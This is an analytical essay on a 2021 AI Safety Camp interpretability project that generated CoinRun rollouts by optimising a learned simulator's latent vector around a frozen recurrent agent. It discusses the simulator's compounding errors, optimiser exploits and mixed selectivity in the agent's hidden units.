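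The team left three documents. AI Safety Camp published a four-paragraph summary in a post called *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 5*. Sharkey presented 24 slides, which include generated samples and curves with short captions. The slides also name Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who were studying CoinRun agents in another camp project. The longest document is the draft, *Saliency as causality*, an undated web article marked as unfinished. It has to-do notes in place of most figures and all statistics, and the sentence that should name the features the team discovered ends with the placeholder "XYZ".

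The slides are evidence that the team ran these optimisations, but none of the documents states how many rollouts the team optimised, how often this succeeded or how much the results varied. For most of the findings, we have only the team's own description.

The project has roots in neuroscience. In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) announced a $44,668 grant for Sharkey to spend the year before his PhD researching ways to monitor the internal processes of artificial agents while they run. During his master's degree, he had worked with a group that studied recurrent network models of the brain as dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to fixed rules. The announcement predates the camp project and doesn't mention it, but the team shows the same interest in the draft, where they argue that researchers should study how an agent's activity moves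 from one state to the next, as well as which features it contains.

### How the generator works

The generator is a variational autoencoder for stretches of play instead of single frames. Unusually, its decoder contains the agent as well as an environment simulator. The simulator is an LSTM with 1,024 units followed by a small convolutional network that expands the LSTM's output into a frame. The simulator generates a frame, the agent updates its hidden state and picks an action, and the simulator uses that action to generate the next frame.

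Write e_t for the simulator's internal state, D for the network that draws the frames and z for the latent vector. One timestep is then

e_t = LSTM(e_(t−1), a_(t−1), z), o_t = D(e_t)

h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t), a_t = A(h_t)

The first line replaces the game engine, and e_t replaces the true state of the world. The second line is the agent, exactly as it runs in the real game.

The team doesn't specify whether z enters at every timestep, as written here, or only sets the starting state e_0. They also don't explain where the agent's own starting state h_0 comes from. One slide shows a real sequence labelled "used for initialization" beside a sequence generated with random actions, so real frames may have set the starting state in that case. If z also controls h_0, the optimiser could give the agent a memory it would never have in play.

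The latent vector z has to encode a lot, because new scenery comes into view as the agent runs. Any scenery that z doesn't specify has to come from what the simulator has learned about CoinRun levels in general. If the agent takes an unusual route, the simulator will probably have to fill in more of the scenery this way.

### Training the simulator around a frozen agent

The draft doesn't give the training loss. The standard one for a variational autoencoder, extended to a sequence, would be

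L = Σ_t ‖ô_t − o_t‖² + β·KL( q(z), N(0, I) )

where o_t is now the recorded frame, ô_t the reconstructed one, q(z) the encoder's distribution and β a weight.

Having the agent in the decoder makes this loss harder to reduce. The agent chooses its actions from reconstructed frames, which differ slightly from the recorded ones, so it may jump where the recording shows it running. Every later frame then fails to match the recording, even if the simulator handled the jump perfectly. If the agent has a 98 per cent chance of repeating the recorded action at each step, the chance that it repeats all of the first 30 is only about 55 per cent. One remedy is to feed the recorded actions to the simulator during training and let the agent choose only afterwards, but it is unclear whether the team did this.

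The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the encoder and the simulator. If training also changed the agent, it could reduce the loss by making the agent's behaviour easier to predict, and the simulator would then model a different agent from the one the team wanted to study. For example, an agent that stands still produces nearly identical frames, which a simulator can reconstruct with very little error.

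As in ordinary activation maximisation, fixed weights don't block gradients, which can still pass back through the agent to the simulator.

Many researchers have trained networks to predict an environment, but usually to help the agent plan or represent things it can't see. Here the agent can access the simulator only through the frames. The team compares the simulator to *The Matrix*, in which people unknowingly live in a simulated world.

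### Three agents in one simulator

A simulator trained on one agent's play could learn that agent's habits instead of the rules of the game. If the recorded agent always jumps near a saw, for example, the simulator could learn to draw a jump whenever a saw is near and ignore the action it receives. Its reconstructions would look right, but the actions of the agent inside it would not affect what happened next, and no gradient would flow from the frames back to those actions.

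The team checked for this by running three agents in the same simulator: a trained one, an untrained one, and one hard-coded to jump right at every timestep. They report that the dynamics stayed "roughly realistic" with all three. The hard-coded agent is the most useful test because we know exactly what it should do. If the simulator ignored actions, that agent would run and jump like the trained one instead of jumping constantly.

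This test is sensible and directly relevant to external memory. In the light-switch example, the light should come on when the agent presses the switch and stay off when a different agent leaves it alone. But the draft cites the comparison with a placeholder, "figXXX", and gives no measurement. "Roughly realistic" may also be too weak a standard, since a simulator can generate plausible motion that doesn't match the action.

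### Optimising the latent vector

Once the simulator works, the researcher freezes all the weights and adjusts only z. The procedure is:

1. Draw a latent vector z at random from the normal distribution N(0, I).
2. Unroll the simulator and the agent together for T timesteps, and store the frames, hidden states, values and actions.
3. Compute the target function J from the stored quantities.
4. Backpropagate from J through every timestep, through both the agent and the simulator, to get ∂J/∂z.
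5. Update the latent vector: z ← z + η · ∂J/∂z, or subtract the gradient to make J smaller.
6. Repeat from step 2 until J stops improving, then watch the rollout.

Step 2 has to run again after every update, because a change in z can change an early action and therefore the rest of the episode.

The light-switch example shows what this gains. An optimiser that could set both frames freely chose a weak press and a light at full strength, which can't happen in play. Now let z be the first observation and let the simulator supply the second. With the same connections and penalties as before, the objective becomes

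J = 0.2z + 0.8z − 0.25( z² + (0.8z)² ) = z − 0.41z²

If z can be at most 1, the best choice is z = 1, so the agent presses as hard as it can and the light comes on at 0.8. This gives an activation of 1.0, which can occur, unlike the slightly higher 1.08 that the free optimiser reached.

The team doesn't give the step size, the number of updates or the length of the rollouts, though in one example the agent jumps over a saw at the 20th timestep. They also don't mention a penalty to keep z in the region the decoder was trained on, like the one Rupprecht and colleagues used for single states. Without one, z can drift far from that region. If z has 100 entries, as it did in Rupprecht and colleagues' work, nearly all random draws from N(0, I) have a length between 8 and 12. An optimised vector of length 30 would be far outside that range, and the rollout might be strange for that reason alone.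 Reporting the length of each optimised vector would be an easy way to check for this.

### High value and changing value

The simplest target in the slides is the agent's value output, raised or lowered over the rollout. A natural way to write it is as an average:

J = (1/T) Σ_t V(h_t)

Chiswick and colleagues show samples for both directions, along with the value during the optimisation. According to the summary, they could do this for whole or partial sequences.

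A rollout with a high average value should show situations in which the agent predicts high return, but it need not contain any notable event. For example, the value can stay high throughout a short, safe path to a nearby coin.

Researchers could also misjudge what the agent values. In the camp's other CoinRun project, Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Langosco as an external collaborator, moved the coin to random positions. Their trained agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. If the agent in the simulator had learned the same thing, its high-value rollouts would still tend to contain a coin, because a simulator trained on ordinary levels would usually draw one at the end. To show whether the agent was responding to the coin or to the end of the level, the simulator would also have to be trained on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

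The next target is more interesting because it depends on the order of events. It is the difference between the value in the second half of the sequence and the value in the first half:

J = average of V(h_t) over the second half − average of V(h_t) over the first half

Adding the same amount to the value at every timestep leaves J unchanged, so the optimiser has to find a rollout in which the agent's prospects change, rather than just make the whole level easier. The team optimised in both directions and was particularly interested in large drops, which they describe as unexpected failures.

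A fall in value is probably more informative than a rise. Value rises in any successful run because the reward is discounted less as the agent nears the coin. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1, an agent certain to reach the coin has a value of 0.82 when it is 20 steps away and 0.90 when it is 10 steps away. A fall usually means that something went wrong or that the agent came across an unexpected danger.

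But this target is rather imprecise for finding sudden failures. In a 20-timestep rollout where the value drops suddenly from 0.9 to 0.1, J is −0.8 if the drop comes exactly halfway, but only −0.4 if it comes after step 15. A steady decline over the whole rollout gives −0.42, slightly better than the late sudden drop. Optimisation therefore favours failures in the middle of the rollout and can produce a gradual decline instead of a sudden failure. Maximising the largest drop between two neighbouring timesteps, V(h_t) − V(h_(t+1)), would avoid this, although it might also favour a momentary flicker in the picture.

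If the method works, it could save a lot of searching for rare failures. The memoryless CoinRun agent from *Understanding RL vision* failed about one level in 200, so collecting 20 failures would take roughly 4,000 levels. Running that many is manageable in a fast game, and the recorded failures really happened, so generated ones would need to show something the recorded ones don't to be worth generating.

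### Prescribed actions

The team also optimised for particular sequences of actions, such as moving backwards for the whole rollout. A CoinRun agent has little reason to move away from the coin, so a rollout in which it keeps doing so might reveal an unusual situation or a mistake.

The slides report success as the percentage of actions that match the prescribed sequence. This percentage can't serve as the target itself, because it changes only when an action flips and its gradient is zero everywhere else. The optimiser needs something smoother. The documents don't specify what the team used, but the obvious choice is the log-probability of the prescribed actions a*_t:

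J = Σ_t log π( a*_t | h_t )

This increases as soon as the agent becomes slightly more inclined towards the right action, even if it still picks another one.

The percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the agent runs right in 90 per cent of ordinary timesteps, a score of 90 per cent for "always run right" shows nothing, whereas 50 per cent for "always run left" would be impressive. Scoring random latent vectors against the same prescribed sequence would provide this baseline.

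Even a perfect score would show only that the agent can take these actions in the simulated frames. The useful result would be an explanation of why it takes them, for example that it backs away because a gap is too wide to jump. The person watching the video still has to find that explanation, and the draft gives no example of one for this target.

### One hidden unit

The target closest to ordinary feature visualisation is the activation of a single entry of the hidden state. For entry i at timestep t it is simply

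J = h_t[i]

The slides show samples that maximise and minimise the activation of "neuron 2", as well as its activation during the optimisation. The purpose of putting the agent inside the generator is to produce such samples. The gradient runs back from one unit at one moment through the agent's memory and the simulated game, and so changes the whole episode.

But the team writes in the draft that most single units were difficult to interpret even with the samples, and that it was "not clear what they encode". In the summary, they go further and claim that individual units have mixed selectivity, noting that neuroscientists have found the same in animals' representations of tasks.

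Mixed selectivity is plausible, but unclear samples aren't enough to establish it. Low resolution, which the team lists as a problem, could hide a simple feature. Poerner and colleagues found another problem in GRU language models that could have the same effect, where many different sequences push a single entry close to its limit and no one sequence is typical.

Running the algorithm from many random latent vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If a unit responds to both saws and platform edges, some optimised rollouts should end at a saw and others at an edge, and the unit should also respond to both in recorded play. If the generator's images are too blurred, none of the rollouts will show a clear object. If many sequences can saturate the unit, the rollouts may be sharp but have nothing in common. The documents don't show which of these patterns the team saw, and they identify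 only one unit by number.

The result also shows why a rising curve is weak evidence of understanding. The optimiser can push the unit's activation as high as it can go and still leave us with no idea what the unit does. The team responded by optimising directions in the hidden state instead of single units, which they later said gave more meaningful samples.

### Most probable actions or sampled ones

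The draft seems inconsistent about how the agent chooses its actions. It describes rollouts made only of modal (most probable) actions, but also describes gradients that pass through random sampling.

Both statements could be true. The team might have sampled actions while training the simulator and used modal ones for the visualisations. They might also have used a straight-through estimator with the modal action, or fed the simulator a blend of actions. The architecture slide has the label "sample" twice, and one may refer to actions, but that doesn't settle which method they used.

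This affects how much the results prove. Even if no gradient passed through the actions at all, the optimisation could still raise many targets, because z also determines the scenery directly. Take a variant of the light switch in which pressing dims the light and z also brightens the room:

h_1 = z, a_1 = h_1, o_2 = 1 − 0.8a_1 + 0.5z, h_2 = 0.2h_1 + o_2

The true gradient of h_2 with respect to z is 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1. Without the path through the action it is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so gradient ascent would move z in the wrong direction. If pressing brightened the light instead, the two gradients would be 1.5 and 0.7, and following either would raise the activation. The activation can therefore rise during optimisation even if the path through the actions is broken. To check the path, one could block it deliberately, repeat the optimisation and see whether the results get worse.

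Using only modal actions also restricts what the method can find. If the agent's preferred action has a probability of 0.6 at every timestep, the chance that it takes the preferred action 20 times in a row is about 1 in 27,000, so the modal rollout is a sequence it would almost never produce when it samples. If the probability is 0.95, the chance is 36 per cent and the restriction matters much less. A small preference can also determine the whole rollout. Suppose an agent in front of a wall assigns a probability of 0.51 to waiting and 0.49 to jumping. It would soon jump if it sampled, but the modal agent would wait until the rollout ended if those probabilities stayed the same.

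### What a rollout adds to a generated frame

The team presents its method as an extension of Rupprecht and colleagues' work, which it describes as generating only single frames. That description is slightly unfair, since the driving agents in the earlier work take short stacks of frames. The larger difference is that the agent in the earlier work plays no part in producing the frames.

| | Rupprecht and colleagues | The 2021 project |
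|---|---|---|
| What the generator produces | One frame or a short stack | A rollout, at least 20 timesteps in one example |
| Effect of the agent's actions | None on the generated frames | They help determine the next frame |
| Memory of the agent studied | Only the frames in the stack | A hidden state |
| Where the authors tried it | About 50 Atari games and a driving simulator | CoinRun |
| Tests with published figures | Scores on reconstructed frames, distance from training frames | None in the text |

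One of Rupprecht and colleagues' results shows why a rollout could be worth the extra effort. They searched for states in which a driving agent would brake. Moving cars and people appeared prominently, but one of the random samples showed an empty road, and the researchers concluded that the agent brakes unnecessarily. They print only the first of the eight frames, so a car may have appeared in a later frame and made the braking reasonable. A recurrent agent could also brake because of something that left its view long before. A rollout would show the events before the braking as well as what the agent did next.

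Single states are much easier to check than whole episodes. Rupprecht and colleagues used two tests, playing from reconstructed frames and looking for the closest training frame. Neither can be applied directly to episodes, because small differences early in a rollout can lead to a completely different episode. The 2021 project's method is better suited to studying memory, but there is much stronger evidence that the older method works.

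### Since 2021

The team wanted to make the samples more realistic, sort the agent's behaviour into distinct types and work out, layer by layer, how the agent computes each one. They also hoped to "un-train" agents by reversing the roles of the two networks, fixing the simulator's weights and letting the agent's change. A researcher would generate rollouts in which the agent assigns a high value to something bad, then penalise that behaviour inside the simulation, where it can't do any harm. The agent might learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so the researcher would then have to test it in the real game.

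The project seems to have no finished paper, public code or independent replication. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to optimise whole rollouts against a recurrent agent's activations. The closest recent studies use similar components for other purposes. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* also studies CoinRun agents and trains a variational autoencoder, but uses its reconstructions to judge the quality of the latent space. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* generates single changed states rather than whole episodes.

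Learned simulators, however, have improved a great deal. The 2021 team called its own simulator small and "architecturally primitive". Clark reports in *Import AI 384* that Google later built GameNGen, which learns to play Doom, trains a generative model on the recorded play, and then runs the game in that model in real time. Google claims high quality over long stretches of play. A simulator this good might remove much of the blur that made the 2021 samples hard to read.

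But a better simulator won't necessarily give better gradients. *Action-Conditioned World Model for CoinRun*, a small software project, compresses each frame into discrete tokens and trains a transformer to predict the next frame's tokens from past tokens and the player's actions. It collects data from several policies, which should make the model less likely to learn one agent's habits. However, choosing a token is a discrete step, like choosing an action. With a recurrent agent inside this simulator, the gradient would have to get past the choice of tokens in every frame as well as the agent's choice of action.

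## Errors of the learned simulator

A rollout can misrepresent the game even if gradients reach every part of it. The agent in the 2021 project plays inside a network that only approximates CoinRun, so the course of a generated episode can depend on an event that would never happen in the real game.

### Small errors over many timesteps

A simulator predicts each frame from its own earlier predictions, so an error at one timestep feeds into the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual bound for this compounding. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and a timestep can multiply the existing error by up to L, then after H timesteps the error is at most about

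ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

When the agent acts inside the simulator, L has to include the agent's reactions. Suppose the simulator gets the brightness wrong by 0.001 at every timestep in the light-switch loop where a change grows by a factor of 1.2 per timestep. The error in the hidden state can reach 0.19 after 20 timesteps and 7.3 after 40. If the researcher replays recorded actions instead, only the hidden state's own factor of 0.2 carries errors forward, and the total error never exceeds 0.00125. A simulator can therefore be very accurate on recorded actions and still fail with an agent in the loop.

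Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the size and shape of compounding errors depend more on the system being predicted than on the data or the model. In CoinRun, small errors probably matter little while the agent runs along a flat platform, but when it lands next to a saw, an error of one pixel can decide whether the level ends. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists hidden information and abrupt events among the things that make long rollouts fragile, and CoinRun has both. It describes several remedies but says that none eliminates the problem.

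The training method also affects a simulator's errors. For *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) trained LSTM simulators to predict the next frame from either the real previous frame or their own previous prediction. Simulators given only their own predictions as input during training were usually the most accurate 100 steps ahead, but their frames were blurrier. When people took over the controls, these simulators also handled unfamiliar situations worse than simulators trained with both kinds of input. This is a concern for feature visualisation, because an optimiser also produces unfamiliar situations.

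### How an optimiser exploits the errors

Simulator errors compound over any long rollout, including one from a random latent vector. Optimisation also selects for errors that raise the target, because a rollout can score highly either through such errors or because the agent really responds to something in it. If true scores and errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the gap between the highest-scoring rollout and a typical one is error.

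Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a Doom game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some rollouts. In the least random version of the simulator, it survived for 2,086 timesteps on average, but in the real game it survived for only 193, slightly fewer than the 210 for an agent acting at random. Making the simulator more random greatly improved survival in the real game, where the best agent lasted 1,092 timesteps, compared with 918 in the simulator.

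Ha and Schmidhuber think the exploit was easy to find partly because the agent could read the simulator's entire hidden state. The agent in the 2021 project receives only frames, and its weights are fixed, so it can't learn such exploits. The optimiser might still find them, because it adjusts z, which controls the simulator from the inside. Adding noise to the simulator's state during optimisation might help for the same reason that random shifts help with photographs.

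*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem in planners, which search for actions that a learned simulator, or world model, predicts will reach a goal. It compares the predicted distance to the goal with the distance after carrying out the plan in the true simulator. When the planner used gradient descent, the predicted distance fell but the true distance hardly improved, so the gap grew as optimisation continued. The cross-entropy method, which samples many plans and then samples again around the best ones, showed practically no gap.

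Sampling isn't always safe, though. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out the plan in the true environment after every iteration of the cross-entropy method. On a navigation task called Wall, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had already solved. These results are compatible with those of Agrawal and colleagues, who measured their gap on a different task, PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found no such losses.

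The model's predictions also gave little sign that the failed plans would fail. On problems that the planner had solved at some point, predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones (0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). On Wall, the predicted end of every failed plan but one was as close to the training data as a real frame. A realistic rollout with a high activation is therefore weak evidence that the same thing would happen in the game.

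### The agent's features or the simulator's habits

An episode that is possible in the game can still mislead if it contains things to which the simulator assigns high probability rather than things the agent detects. "Understanding RL Vision", which studied a memoryless CoinRun agent, argues that a trustworthy explanation should not depend on another model that badly distorts information, and a learned simulator could easily be such a model.

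Without a learned prior, the same researchers got only clouds of colour. They used real frames instead, but that is also a strong constraint. *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a scale from no constraint to dataset examples, with learned generators near the dataset end. Moving towards that end makes the images more realistic but increases the risk that they show mere correlations. In practice, one has to judge whether a given prior is strong enough to hide what the network detects.

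In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tested whether a generator trained on normal photographs would make every visualisation look like a normal photograph, whatever the classifier had learned. They trained three image classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They then visualised all three classifiers with the same generator. The images for altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, so the generator had not simply reproduced the look of its training photographs.

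They also tried a recurrent network, an LSTM that classifies human activities in video, and generated 160 frames for each output. The transitions between frames were not smooth, which was informative because shuffling the frames of a real video also made little difference to the network's decision. A simulator that can only produce continuous play would have hidden this, because its rollouts would look orderly even if the agent ignored order.

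The strength of the prior also affects which object the optimiser produces. Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 for a saw and 0.9 for a box, but the simulator assigns the box ten times the probability. If the optimiser maximises the activation plus α times the logarithm of the probability, it produces the box when α exceeds 0.043. Repeating the optimisation with several values of α would show which objects depend on α.

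A CoinRun version of Nguyen and colleagues' test would use two agents with different known habits, such as one that runs to the coin and one that runs to the end of the level. The simulator would have to learn from play in which the coin can be anywhere. If high-value rollouts look the same for both agents, those rollouts show the simulator's habits rather than the agents'.

### Faults in the 2021 simulator

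*Saliency as causality* reports several faults. The team turned off CoinRun's background images to make the game easier to simulate, so every background is black. The memoryless CoinRun agent once mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. If the recurrent agent makes similar mistakes, this simulator can't show them.

The simulator also sometimes continued play after the agent reached the coin, which ends the level in the real game. This could affect the search for sudden drops in value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is close to 1 just before the agent takes the coin. If play then resumes 100 timesteps from another coin, the value falls to about 0.37, and the optimiser finds a large drop even though the agent hasn't failed. It is unclear from the draft whether this happened.

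The team said that CaveFlyer, a game with richer dynamics, "looked out of reach of a model of our size". This was only an impression, because they had not trained a CaveFlyer simulator to completion.

### Three checks

The easiest check is to run the agent many times in both the simulator and the game and compare its scores, value estimates and hidden states. One can compare the hidden states by training a classifier to tell simulated from real ones. If it does no better than chance on new examples, any remaining difference is at least hard to find. The overall comparison extends the test in which Rupprecht and colleagues let agents play from reconstructed frames, and it catches errors that are common in ordinary play.

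An agent can score similarly in the simulator and the real game even when the simulator is inaccurate. In one of Ha and Schmidhuber's noisier settings, the agent survived for 732 timesteps in the simulator and 753 in the game, although the simulator could not keep track of the number of monsters. Comparing scores also reveals little about the rare errors that an optimiser finds, because ordinary rollouts seldom contain them.

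Replaying the generated actions in the real game tests a particular rollout. The researcher needs a matching start, which means either beginning the rollout from recorded play or building a level that copies the simulated one. The agent's hidden state has to match too. The game then carries out the generated actions while the agent receives the game's frames, and the researcher compares

Δ = J_simulator − J_game

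where J is the target being maximised. A large positive gap suggests that the optimiser exploited an error. It is worth repeating this during the optimisation, as Tian and colleagues do, because an early rollout may be genuine even if the final one is not.

The simulated and real episodes can also diverge because their level layouts differ. If the real level has a platform where the simulator generated a chasm, the episodes will differ even if the simulator handles both features correctly. One should therefore examine the first frame where they diverge. One should also let the agent choose its own actions in the real game, since replaying the generated actions doesn't show whether the agent would choose them there.

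The third check is to train another simulator independently and repeat the optimisation. The two latent spaces won't correspond, so the researcher has to compare the events in the rollouts rather than the latent vectors. If a unit's best rollout contains a saw in one simulator and a strange flicker in the other, at least one result probably depends on an accident of that simulator's training.

This check misses errors that both simulators share. On the Wall task, some position labels in the released training data did not match the frames, and many of the failed plans exploited the resulting error. Penalising disagreement among five models raised success from 39 to 61 per cent, but a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82 per cent. Two simulators trained on black backgrounds would likewise agree about the backgrounds. Using a different architecture and another agent's play would make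 the second simulator more independent.

Tian and colleagues' remedy suggests an addition that would take less work. They train a small network to infer actions from consecutive states, apply it to the predicted states, and penalise plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall to 76 per cent without retraining the world model. For CoinRun, such a network would measure how closely the simulated movement follows the agent's actions, which the 2021 draft describes only as "roughly realistic". It could check only what the frames show, so it couldn't distinguish between the CoinRun actions that do nothing.

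### Simulators from 2017 to 2026

The 2021 team cites Chiappa and colleagues' simulators, which already worked over fairly long stretches, predicting 100 to 200 steps ahead in ten Atari games, a car-racing game and 3D mazes. When a person played simulated Pong for 500 timesteps, the score and movement remained accurate. In the mazes, the walls were still in place after the player turned through 360 degrees, so the simulator had retained what was off screen. It was less reliable in long corridors and had trouble tracking several ghosts in Ms Pacman.

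The simulator also sometimes learned the wrong cause of an event. If a certain series of actions always accompanied an event in the training data, the simulator could predict the event from those actions alone. An agent could then trigger the event in the simulator by taking those actions, even when the real cause was absent, and the optimiser could easily exploit this.

Chiappa and colleagues could backpropagate over only 20 steps because of memory limits. They trained on 16 sequences at a time, whereas feature visualisation can optimise a single rollout, so the same memory might hold roughly 320 steps, or fewer once the agent's own memory use is counted. Their faster simulator, which can skip drawing intermediate frames, doesn't help here because the agent needs every frame as input.

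Google's Genie models are far more realistic. Genie 2 generates frames by diffusion and can reconstruct objects that have left the view. But Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reports a limit of 60 seconds, with most examples lasting 10 to 20. TechRadar's *Google Genie 3 lets you create 3D worlds* describes a demonstration in which paint marks on a wall remained after the viewer looked away and back. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* notes that details can still drift in longer simulations.

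These models are much less useful for feature visualisation than their quality suggests. Google offers Genie 4 to testers and will soon offer it to subscribers and some API users. Such a service returns video without gradients, so an outside researcher could only search by trial and error. In Genie 4, the language model Gemini also steers the scene between the user's inputs to keep it coherent, according to a Google article quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). An event in a rollout might therefore come from Gemini rather than from the agent's actions.

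Even with the weights, a diffusion model would need a lot of computation and memory. If each frame takes 20 denoising steps, the gradient for a rollout of 20 frames has to pass through 400 runs of the network. Storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest saves memory but adds computation.

The world models that Tian and colleagues tested look less impressive but are more practical, because their developers released the weights. Agrawal and colleagues backpropagated through one of them, DINO-WM, whose predictor is a transformer. After they fine-tuned it on deliberately difficult inputs, gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. But Tian and colleagues' plans cover only 25 actions, and the models predict image-encoder features instead of pixels. An agent that takes pixels as input would also need a decoder, which could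 add errors.

### Using the agent's own world model

Some agents already contain a simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, for example, has a recurrent network that predicts what the agent will see next, and a small controller that chooses actions from an encoding of the current frame and the network's hidden state. *Saliency as causality* suggests using such a model for the visualisation. The researcher would then train an external simulator only to correct the model's errors and to represent anything the agent uses as external memory.

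Without that correction, the simulator and the agent share errors. Suppose pressing the switch gives a brightness of 1 − 0.8a, but the agent's model predicts 0.8a. A rollout in that model shows the light getting brighter, as the agent expects, and the gradient through the light has the wrong sign. The external simulator would have to learn the difference, 1 − 1.6a, from recorded play, which it can't do reliably if the agent rarely presses the switch.

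An uncorrected rollout is useful for finding out what the agent expects, and comparing it with the game could reveal a false expectation. Such rollouts are poor for finding unexpected failures, because the model is wrong about the same things as the agent. In Ha and Schmidhuber's design, the simulator's hidden state is also the agent's memory, so an optimiser that adjusts that state directly can give the agent a memory that it could never reach by playing the game.

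## Single units or directions in the hidden state

The 2021 team had to choose which quantity in the hidden state to maximise, and even a perfect copy of CoinRun would not have settled that choice. They tried single entries, as researchers do with image classifiers, but couldn't tell what most of them encoded.

A channel in a convolutional network is easier to interpret than an entry of a GRU's hidden state, because the channel's activations form a map that one can lay over the picture to see which objects activate it. A hidden-state entry is a single number with no position, and it can combine information from anywhere on the screen and any earlier moment. The layers that compute the policy and the next hidden state take weighted sums of all the entries, so training does little to encourage a separate entry for each feature. But the gates act on each entry separately, which may favour single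 entries for features that the agent has to keep or erase independently.

A hidden state that preserves spatial layout can be surprisingly easy to interpret. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a map of the board. The researchers could label 75 by inspection and found that 59 channels hold planned routes. In these, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in the channel's direction. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. This is good evidence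 for the labels. However, the agent sees the whole board, so its memory holds plans rather than objects that have gone out of view.

### Mixed selectivity

The term "mixed selectivity" comes from neuroscience. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, reported that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, define it as a response to several statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables, and nonlinear otherwise.

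Nonlinear mixing is useful because some functions cannot be computed by thresholding a weighted sum of the original signals. Suppose one neuron encodes a stimulus S and another a context C, each 0 or 1, and a third should fire when exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of S and C gives this result. If another neuron computes the product SC, the third can use the sum S + C − 2SC, which is 1 when it should fire and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes S + C would not help, because the third neuron can already compute that sum.

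Single units in trained networks can also respond to more than one variable. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that 21.6 per cent of units in a recurrent network that makes context-dependent decisions responded to both the task rule and the sensory stimuli. Sharkey, who worked on the 2021 project, later led a review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which argues that networks don't naturally divide into single units. The 21.6 per cent result and the review's argument make the team's claim about the CoinRun agent's units more plausible.

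### Two features in two units

Take a hidden state with two units and two features, A and B, whose strengths lie between 0 and 1. A adds (0.71, 0.71) to the state and B adds (0.71, −0.71), so

h_1 = 0.71A + 0.71B

h_2 = 0.71A − 0.71B

Let A be a saw and B a coin. Maximising unit 1 gives A = B = 1, an episode that contains both. A viewer might conclude that the unit detects saws next to coins, although either object raises it on its own. Now maximise the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead:

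0.71h_1 + 0.71h_2 ≈ A

The two contributions from B cancel. The optimiser produces a saw but does not push for or against a coin, which appears only if the simulator or the starting latent vector supplies one. Over many runs, every episode should contain a saw and only some should contain a coin.

This works because the two features' directions are perpendicular. If B added (1, 0) instead, the same target would equal about A + 0.71B, and the optimiser would include the coin again. Maximising unit 2 would then isolate the saw, because B would no longer affect that unit. The best direction to maximise for a feature can therefore differ from the direction the feature adds to the state.

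When two units represent three features, no direction isolates any one of them. If the features lie 120 degrees apart, each one lowers the target for each of the others by half its own strength. Maximising the target for saws would then remove coins and boxes from the episode, and a viewer might think that the agent had a feature for saws that appear without coins or boxes.

The example also assumes that units add features together. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that brains almost always mix different features nonlinearly to some degree. If a unit computes A × B, an episode with both objects correctly shows what the unit responds to. Removing the coin from the episode would distinguish the two cases, because the activation falls by half if the unit adds the features and to zero if it multiplies them.

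### Finding the directions

Researchers rarely know A and B in advance. They usually record the hidden state over many levels and look for directions d in the recordings. The target is then d · h_t, and the rest of the optimisation stays the same.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to it, and so on. It relies on important features causing large variation and lying in perpendicular directions. PCA worked well in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), where the first principal component of an agent's 128 LSTM cell values acted as a clock. But it can fail even in the two-unit example. If A and B are independent and vary equally, the states spread equally in all directions, and the ones PCA returns depend on chance. If saws and coins tend to appear together,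 the first component is (1, 0), which is unit 1 again.

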